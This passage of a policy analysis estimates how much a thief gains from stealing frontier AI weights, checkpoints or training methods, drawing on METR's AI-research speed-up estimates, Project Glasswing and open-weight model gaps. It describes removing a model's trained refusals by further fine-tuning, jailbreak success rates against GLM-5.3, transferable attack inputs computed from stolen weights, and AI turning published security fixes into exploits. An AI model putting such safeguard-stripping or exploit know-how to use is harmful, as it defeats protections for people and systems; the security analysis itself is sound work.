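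They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is an index combining many test results, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

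METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

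A thief could not expect the same doubling just by copying the model. Models improve through both larger training runs and better methods, and AI research assistance mainly speeds up improvement in methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

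Improving methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of each. Doubling the labour with the same compute makes methods improve only 1.4 times as fast. AI has to multiply the labour by four to nine to make them improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

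In this model, a thief that is short of chips has to divide them between running the stolen AI as a researcher and running the experiments it proposes. If the thief moves half its experiment chips to running the AI, the fall in experiments alone slows its progress on methods by about 30%, and the AI's extra labour has to make up for that loss before the thief's progress speeds up. The thief also still needs skilled people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

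The gain also depends on what the thief could have used instead. If the stolen model doubled the thief's pace of progress, but a free model would have raised it by 60% anyway, the theft speeds progress up by only a quarter. In the example above, a speed-up of that size added a month and a half of progress over half a year. The effect is modest, but it would grow as models take over more of the research. A pledge should therefore set a lower threshold for models that are good at AI research, at least when the thief is a state with large data centres.

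### What exclusive access is worth

A theft also ends the victim's sole use of the model. In the worked example, the victim's lead over the thief falls from six months to three, so the victim loses the same three months that the thief gains. But the formula does not put a value on what the victim could have done with those months.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of them, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of the 267 could have had access. They could use Chinese models, but the best scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

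Mosk counted the software flaws that each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026 and compared how the two groups changed after the launch. This comparison assumes that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk found no significant sign that the groups were diverging in the months before the firms got access, and no effect when testing a pretend launch a year earlier.

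The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. They had averaged 29 flaws per firm each month, so this is about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to roughly two and a half times their previous level. The firms' own teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. The firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

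American and Chinese firms differ in many ways besides access to one model, so Mosk also compared the 13 with 26 large firms from outside China that were not members at the launch. In that comparison, the increase was only about 40%. It had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations. The gap with the Chinese firms was also fairly small in April and May and widened later, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. The true effect of access is probably between them.

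It is less clear that the head start prevented attacks. Attackers exploited the 13 firms' flaws within three months of disclosure at a rate of about 6.5 a month, both before and after the launch. With so few cases, a moderate rise or fall could have gone unnoticed. Mosk also points out that attackers had mostly developed their attacks on secret flaws before April, so any benefit would take time to appear.

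The study is useful for estimating a thief's uplift because it makes the comparison a gain test requires, between firms that had a frontier model and firms that had weaker AI tools rather than no AI. It suggests that well-staffed organisations can benefit greatly from a better model within months, at least in one kind of work. But Anthropic ran the model for these firms and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A thief would have to provide its own chips, and would have no reason to limit itself to defence.

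The study shows less about what the victim loses. No firm in it lost access or saw a rival gain it. A theft would not have stopped Microsoft from finding flaws in Windows, but it would have left the firms less time to fix flaws before an attacker with the same model could find them. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk measured an increase of only about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms. If someone had stolen the model that spring, the thief could have searched for the same flaws while most of them were probably still unfixed. The same theft a year later would have mattered much less, even with an equally long head start, if the firms had worked through the backlog by then.

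### Estimating what nobody can observe

The counterfactual is still the weak point, because no one can observe what would have happened without the theft. If the thief says it was two months from building its own version and the victim says the thief was two years away, neither can prove it.

Part of the counterfactual does become observable, because open-weight models are public and anyone can test when one matches the stolen model. The thief would have used whichever came first, an open model or its own, so the head start is at most L_open. The victim can set this limit without knowing the state of the thief's secret research. If the thief wants to argue that it gained less, it can show what it had already built. This method fails if developers stop publishing strong models, as Chinese developers may. The head start would then depend on L_own, which is harder to estimate than L_open.

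The victim cannot wait six months to see when an open-weight model catches up, so it has to rely on forecasts. These are more credible if both sides, or a panel they both accept, write them down at regular intervals before anyone knows of a theft, because nobody could then have adjusted them to fit an accusation.

Applying a pledge also requires knowing only whether the head start exceeds the threshold, not its exact length. Suppose the threshold is three months, the thief would have needed six to ten months to match the victim's best model, and setting up the stolen model takes one or two months. The head start is then between four and nine months, which exceeds the threshold across the whole range.

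| Stolen item | Lowest head start | Highest head start | Above three months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's best model | 4 months | 9 months | Yes |
| A model three months behind it | 1 month | 6 months | Uncertain |
| A model twelve months behind it | None | None | No |

The estimates are vague, but they still decide two of the three cases. For the remaining case, the parties would need to agree on a rule in advance. They could use the middle of the range, three and a half months, which is just over the threshold, or they could require the whole range to be above it. Using the middle seems better, because nobody can take back a copied model.

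Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind. Cotra explains that it is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, so the speedup has to be estimated. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on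 its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

So a threshold can work even though it depends on a counterfactual and a forecast. But it took months to settle whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold, even though the company and its evaluator were cooperating and had much of the same data. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate of two times. Two rival governments would have less data and more reason to disagree, so their ranges would have to be wide. They would also need to decide before any theft who makes the estimate.

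## Stolen model weights: frontier models, older checkpoints and loss of value

The head-start formula is easiest to apply to model weights, because the file is a working model and anyone who holds it can test what it does. Specialists also rank weights high among the things to protect. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, whose top priority was deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Hardware that protects weights and other sensitive material while a model runs ranked fourth.

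No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be public knowledge. The intruders at OpenAI and Mercor took other material. Any estimate of what stolen weights are worth therefore has to rely on the nearest comparison, models whose developers publish their weights.

### What the file gives its holder

Someone with the weights and enough chips can use the model at once, without an account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists the advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can run the model privately, adapt it to a task and pay only for computing, and the provider can't later change or withdraw it. A thief gets the same advantages. An intelligence service would probably value the privacy most, since a company that runs a commercial service can see from a customer's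 requests what the customer is working on.

The holder of stolen weights also escapes most of the model's safeguards. Programs that screen requests and answers, staff who look for misuse, and the power to close an account all stay with the company when someone copies the weights. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that a holder can often reverse this easily. The usual method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies.

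Anthropic staff tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. But even if Claude's safeguards are that good, a thief with Claude's weights would face only the safeguards trained into the model, and could remove those with further training.

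If the model is already on sale, this freedom is most of what the thief gains, since a state that wants translations or ordinary programming can often pay for them. The head-start formula compares the stolen model with open-weight models and the thief's own, but not with paid access. It therefore overstates the gain for everyday uses and fits best where the company would refuse the customer or the thief wants to hide the work.

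A thief who has the weights can also change the model, for example by training it on military documents or hacking tools.

Finally, the thief can use the stolen model's outputs to train another model. This can transfer much of the stolen model's skill to a smaller model that needs fewer chips, or to the next model the thief was already going to build. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, but a commercial service normally returns only the fragments it chose. With the weights, the thief can record all the probabilities, which give the second model more to learn from. The thief can also read the model's full reasoning, which companies often show to customers only in summary, and no company is monitoring for suspicious numbers of requests.

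A file of stolen weights does not contain the training data, training software or records of failed experiments that the owner can use to build a successor model.

### Which version the thief gets

A theft of "the model" could mean the theft of any of several different files. A released frontier model is the best understood, since customers have used it and outsiders have tested it. An unreleased model may give the thief capabilities that nobody outside the company has prepared for, and the company may not have finished making it safe.

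A base model is the result of the main stage of training, before later stages teach the model to answer questions, carry out tasks and refuse harmful requests. A thief has no refusals to remove, but must do the later training itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so this disadvantage is growing. A stolen base model would be impressive but hard for a gang to use, though it might be valuable to a state with experienced developers.

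Developers also save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a fault. Besides the weights, these files often contain running averages that the training procedure uses to calculate how far to move each weight. A thief who had these files, similar data and enough chips could continue the training run from that point.

Checkpoints of the same model can differ greatly in capability depending on when they were saved, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, testers had worked with two versions of the model. One was an early internal checkpoint whose hacking ability was very close to that of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI sold to the public. The other was the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. Epoch AI found that some people had dismissed Mythos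 Preview as nothing special based on results from the early version.

Two governments could disagree about how significant a theft of model weights was, because the victim would describe the finished model and the thief would describe an earlier checkpoint. To settle the dispute, somebody would have to test the victim's copy of the exact file that the thief took.

An incomplete copy of a model's weights is usually worth much less than its size suggests. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a middle layer is missing, the later layers receive numbers unlike those they were trained on, and the model produces nonsense. A thief with developers and chips could try to rebuild a small missing part by training a replacement until the model's answers matched those of the owner's public service, but rebuilding half a model would take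 far more training. Since the last piece stolen is worth so much more than the first, a pledge should count pieces from separate thefts together.

The remaining possibility is that the stolen model is a finished version that its owner has since improved on. Its worth depends on how quickly stolen models lose value.

### Why a stolen model loses value

Stolen weights don't change after the theft, but they lose value as other developers catch up, the same capability gets cheaper, and defenders fix the weaknesses that the model could have exploited. These changes happen at different speeds, and the head-start formula includes only the first.

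Falling costs can make a stolen model pointless to run even before an open-weight model catches up with it. AISI compared the cost of completing hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

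These advertised prices include whatever profit each company adds, while a thief would pay only for chips and electricity, so the true difference in how much computing the models use is uncertain. Still, a thief with a limited number of chips would want to run the model that got the most work out of them, and within half a year that could easily be a free one.

The cost of making a model of a given capability also falls over time, so stealing one saves the thief less. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2, which is within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot got almost the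 same result less than six months later with about a tenth of the computation.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the best models within a year. A gang that could not run a stolen frontier model could therefore have waited up to a year for a similarly capable model that it could run.

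Defenders reduce the damage that a model can do, whoever has it, by fixing flaws in software. A thief with Mythos Preview could no longer use any flaw that the companies in Project Glasswing had fixed. But the model would still be just as effective against other badly written software.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers until the fix reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for around $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Defenders have adapted only when the fix reaches the machines that need it, which may be long after someone has found the flaw.

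### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best recent figure for how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka counts the days since a closed public model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

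The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day each day since because no better open-weight model has come out, and it will shrink when one does. A thief's head start therefore depends partly on luck. By Raschka's dates, an equally capable open-weight model came out about nine weeks after Fable 5.1. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and took a month to set it up would have had a head start of about five weeks.

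Other ways of measuring give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, when the questions end up in the training data. If so, public tests make open-weight models look closer than they are.

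Most estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity are longer than Raschka's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The July gap was nearer four months on 70 narrow tasks, which each test a particular skill, and nearer seven on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps.

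AISI's latest test suggests that open-weight models trail closed ones by about five months. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from November matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February in hacking but only one from December in general ability, so closed companies' lead over it was shorter in hacking. The difference between Raschka's three months and Barry's six and a half may therefore be due as much to the tests as to the skills.

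### The head start from three thefts

These gaps can go directly into the formula for the head start, which is the time the thief would otherwise wait for an equal model, minus the stolen model's age and the time needed to set it up. The table uses a gap of three months for overall capability, from Raschka, and six and a half months for cybersecurity, the midpoint of Barry's range.

| Stolen model | Head start overall | Head start in cybersecurity |
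|---|---|---|
| The best public model | 3 − 1 = 2 months | 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 months |
| An unreleased model, assumed to be 3 months ahead of it | 6 − 1 = 5 months | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 months |
| A version 6 months behind the best public model | None (3 − 6 − 1 = −4) | None (6.5 − 6 − 1 = −0.5) |

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Setting up the file takes one month.
- The thief could not have built an equal model sooner than the open-weight developers.
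- Those developers will take as long to match today's best model as they took to match earlier ones.
- The unreleased model is three months ahead of the public one.

The three-month lead for the unreleased model is a guess. Raschka compares only public models and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview on April 7, two months before the company released its successor, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic must have had the preview for some time before April 7. So a three-month lead is plausible for at least one company, but another company's unreleased model might have hardly any lead.

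The most surprising figure is the head start of only two months from stealing the best public model, since this is the most capable AI that anyone can buy. Two months falls short of a three-month threshold, so if the negotiators relied on a single index of general ability, they might have to treat the theft as minor. Measuring each dangerous capability separately and taking the largest head start, which is 5.5 months here, would put the theft above the threshold.

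The results also depend heavily on which estimate of the gap is used. With the nine-month gap from private tests, the best public model would give an overall head start of eight months, and the version six months behind would give two months instead of none. With CAISI's six-month gap, that older version would still give none. Under most of the measurements, though not all, the older version gives no overall head start. The finding that it gives no head start in cybersecurity is less robust, because the margin is only half a month.

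The head start also depends on who the thief is. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, most thieves would have to wait for American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, so the overall head start over the best public model would rise to about five months. But the Chinese state could presumably still use Moonshot's models, so its own head start would stay near two months.

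### Mythos Preview and the problem of sudden jumps

The formula works best when models improve at a steady pace, but Mythos Preview was ahead of that pace. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

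Most of those tests measure how well a model can *exploit* a flaw, which means building an attack that uses it. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and progress in it is harder to see. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI acknowledged in a later update that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

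Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for moving data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and their lead maintainer saw no sign that this one did better. Someone who stole the model in April would therefore have become much better at building attacks but perhaps not much better at finding flaws to exploit, although getting fewer false alarms overall would have saved them time.

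In the summer, a forecaster might have estimated that the advantage from stealing Mythos Preview's weights would last about a year, until an open-weight model matched it. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open-weight models were another four to seven months behind closed ones. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the forecast would have ranged from seven to twenty months.

A free model as good as Mythos Preview arrived at the very start of that range, or earlier. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which came out just over four months after Mythos Preview, but they did not show that it was equally good. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, which is slightly better than Mythos Preview, in AISI's test. The wait was therefore between four and seven months. Allowing a month for setup,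 the thief's head start would have been three to six months instead of nearly a year.

Some people had expected the lead to disappear quickly. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI thought other models with the same capabilities would probably follow. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was already too late to keep such capabilities from malicious users. The best open-weight model AISI had tested by then only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, so the claim was premature, though by months rather than years.

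The error in the forecast is less serious for a pledge than it looks, because a head start of three months and one of eleven would both have met a three-month threshold. It would matter in deciding when the model stops counting as a frontier model. A panel that in June had put the head start at one year would still have been protecting Mythos Preview next spring, long after anyone could download an equally good model.

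### Whether old checkpoints still matter

The table mostly supports ignoring every model more than six months behind the frontier, which would be convenient for negotiators, but there are reasons to hesitate.

A dangerous capability does not become safe with age. A model that can turn a published fix into an attack will be able to do so for as long as fixes take time to reach users. But a gain test measures only the danger a theft adds. GLM-5.3 can already turn published fixes into attacks and is free to download, so stealing a model of the same ability would not make the world more dangerous.

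The objection is stronger for skills in which open-weight models have not caught up. For example, the developer of an open-weight model might leave material on dangerous biology out of the training data. The model could then match an old closed model on every general test while knowing much less about viruses, and an old checkpoint of the closed model would still add that knowledge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but a model can answer more freely without knowing as much. Someone therefore has to test open-weight models on each skill before an old checkpoint loses its protection for that skill.

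An old model can also help a thief attack a newer one. The thief can use the stolen weights to calculate inputs that make the old model fail, and these inputs sometimes work on related models too. They are more likely to work if the newer model was built from the same base model, which is now common. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training stages after the main one. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3.

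Measuring a theft only by head start misses this kind of intelligence gain. The gain lasts until the owner trains a new base model, or longer if an army or government office keeps using the old version because replacing it is slow. A pledge could account for this by basing significance on what still depends on the stolen model rather than on the model's age.

Stolen weights also reveal some of the developer's methods. A competent engineer can work out from the file the number and size of the layers and how they connect, though not the data or the sequence of training steps. If the design contains an idea that rivals have not discovered, an old checkpoint reveals it just as fully as a new one would. The thief then gains an algorithmic secret, and its value depends on how long the idea would otherwise have stayed secret, not on how good the old model is.

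The strongest argument for taking old checkpoints seriously concerns base models. When Kimi K3's weights came out, which AISI had expected at the end of July, the model was 95 days behind the closed frontier, so it was roughly level with the best public model of late April. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the best public model of early September, so further training had improved the same base by about four months of frontier progress. If a thief could do the same with a stolen base model, discounting for the file's age would understate the theft's value.

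However, the thief could have started from Kimi K3, which is free. The stolen base model helps only if it is a better starting point for further training than the best free one. Nobody publishes that comparison, since the usual tests measure finished models. Companies that keep their weights private may have trained their base models with much more computation, as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 suggests. But Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score without it, so the extra computation may not make an old base model much better than a free one. A pledge should count a base model as losing value more slowly than the finished models built on it, at least when the thief is a state whose developers know how to train it further.

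## Algorithmic secrets

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the result of the developer's methods, but only hints of the methods themselves. Those methods can be worth more than the model, but they are much harder to value because nobody can test them the way they can test the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who published their RAND study in July 2026 after consulting 20 experts, call these methods algorithmic insights. They mean any technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example by making it more capable or cheaper to run. Weights and raw datasets don't count. Neither does public knowledge, unless a company has built it into an unpublished implementation of its own. The study divides insights by the stage at which developers use them:

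- **Training.** The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It lets chips process the words of a text in parallel instead of one after another.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred.
- **Inference and deployment.** These methods make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

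All three examples are public now, so they only illustrate what a secret might be like.

An insight's value to a thief depends largely on its transferability and shelf life. *Transferability* is how easily the insight works in other models, on other chips or for other tasks. A trick for getting more speed out of one company's chips may be useless to a rival with different ones. *Shelf life* is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage before something better replaces it or others discover it independently, which can take weeks or years.

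RAND researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, the idea behind the transformer is so compact that it could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

### A model now or better models later

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately. It has to train a model to benefit from a stolen insight, but it can use that insight in every model it trains from then on. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They give the hypothetical example of a state that obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before anyone published it, which could have made each of the state's later models much more useful.

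Their argument applies only if the thief has the compute, data and talent to act on what it learns. Chips and engineers matter even more for stolen algorithmic secrets than for stolen weights, because the thief usually has to train a model and not just run one. A criminal gang could do little with a training recipe except sell it.

A state with good developers and too few chips is more worrying, since better methods can make up for some missing hardware. The RAND paper cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

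### Turning a secret into months

The RAND study does not estimate the value of any particular theft. One way to estimate it is with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

Suppose a secret lets the thief reach the same result with a third of the computation. It has then multiplied the thief's effective compute by three. Call this multiplier *m*. Without the theft, the thief's effective compute would still have grown, by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* months it would have grown by g^(t/12). The secret is worth however many months that growth would have taken to reach *m*:

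t = 12 ln(m) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, better methods roughly triple effective compute each year. They also estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. The effective compute of a developer that keeps up with both trends therefore grows about 15-fold a year. A secret with *m* = 3 saves that developer 12 × ln 3 / ln 15, or about five months. A developer that cannot get more chips and relies on better methods alone would need about a year to make the same gain.

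So the secret saves the slower developer more than twice as much time. Restricting a country's chip supply therefore makes other people's methods more attractive to steal. The slower developer isn't necessarily the more dangerous thief, though, because a developer with more chips can do more with each month it gains.

With a threshold of three months, a secret would have to roughly double the effective compute of the fast-growing developer to count as significant. For the developer with no new chips, an increase of about a third would be enough. On the shortest estimate of the open-weight gap, stealing the weights of the best public model would have given a head start of only about two months in overall capability, which is less than a single good training method could give.

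The formula assumes that the thief would not have learned the method soon anyway. If it would have had the method working in *s* months without the theft, and needs *d* months to put the stolen version to use, the head start H is at most s − d:

H = min(t, s − d)

For a training method, *d* can be long, because the thief gains nothing until it has trained a model with the method. The thief can, however, apply an inference method to a model it already runs.

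### How fast effective compute grows

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period, or 2.83-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other, similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

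Despite that agreement, Ho found in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that estimates of algorithmic progress in the main stage of training ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and no test stays useful for long enough to compare models many years apart. Ho also accepted a criticism of the 2024 study, which had assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

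MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher estimates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. For models from 2023 to 2025, the paper finds that the computation needed to reach a given test score fell 16-fold a year using the median across score levels and about 60-fold using a weighted average. The author expects a fall of roughly 20-fold in the following year. These figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, so they fit the case of a thief who is behind.

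Gundlach and colleagues estimate a rate of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, lower than the estimate in Ho's original study. The table shows what these rates imply for a secret that triples effective compute.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Value if the thief's compute is fixed | Value if its compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 18 months | 5.6 months |
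| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 study) | 12 months | 4.9 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 guess) | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 4.4 months | 2.9 months |

The lower two rates leave out post-training, so the rates do not all measure the same thing. The estimates differ almost tenfold, but for a thief whose compute is growing quickly, the value of the secret only varies between about three and six months. For a thief with no new chips, it varies between four months and a year and a half.

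Fivefold annual growth in compute still looks reasonable for the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computation over time. If AI is now speeding up research, though, all of these values for the months a stolen secret saves are probably too high. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A thief whose own progress doubled in speed would need half as long to make any given gain, so each stolen secret would save it half as many months.

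Ho's review also notes that much of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often artificial data. RAND counts a new way of cleaning or generating data as an insight, but not the data itself. A thief who learned the method would still have to produce the data, which adds to *d*.

### Why the multiplier depends on the thief

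Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that *m* varies for some of the most important methods, although the discussion above treats it as a fixed number.

Researchers trained very small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computation needed by a factor (*m*) of less than two. If that is typical of the methods companies keep secret today, most single secrets would fall short of a three-month threshold for a thief whose computing power is growing quickly.

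Stealing several secrets at once helps less than their separate gains suggest. The separate gains from all the changes tested multiply to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. For a developer growing 15-fold a year, the full set would be worth about nine months, rather than the 14 months found by adding up the value of each change. A panel that valued stolen secrets one by one would therefore overstate a large theft.

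Unlike most of the other changes, the transformer gives a larger advantage as the amount of computation grows, so a large developer gains more from it than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When the researchers extended their results to the scale of 2023 models, two changes whose advantage grows with computation accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data.

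This qualifies RAND's claim that the advantage from a stolen insight compounds across later models. If a method's *m* stays at two, the thief has the same lead in every generation, about three months at 15-fold growth. The lead widens only if the method works better at larger scale and the thief keeps adding chips.

Ho points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to scales about five orders of magnitude larger. Whether an effect measured in tiny models holds at those scales is partly a guess.

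*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) compared companies. It found that 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance came from their large and growing compute, but that among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This result and that of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly studied methods that the whole field came to share, while Mertens measured what companies still do differently.

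If Mertens is right, stolen methods would help least with overtaking the world's best model and most with building a cheap model that is good enough. A 61-fold efficiency gain would be worth about 18 months to a developer growing 15-fold a year. But that figure is extreme because it compares the most efficient developer with the least, and a thief would have to learn nearly everything the better company does to get the full gain.

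### Four months from o1 to R1

Reasoning models illustrate how much a secret's shelf life matters. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024. It worked through problems at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was equivalent to using ten times as much computation in the main stage of training, though reasoning models also cost more to run. By the formula, a secret with *m* = 10 is worth about ten months to a developer growing 15-fold a year.

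DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1. Suppose a spy had stolen OpenAI's method for DeepSeek on the day o1 came out, and DeepSeek had needed a month to use it. The head start would have been the smaller of ten months and 4 − 1 = 3 months, so the theft of one of the most valuable methods of recent years would only just have met a three-month threshold.

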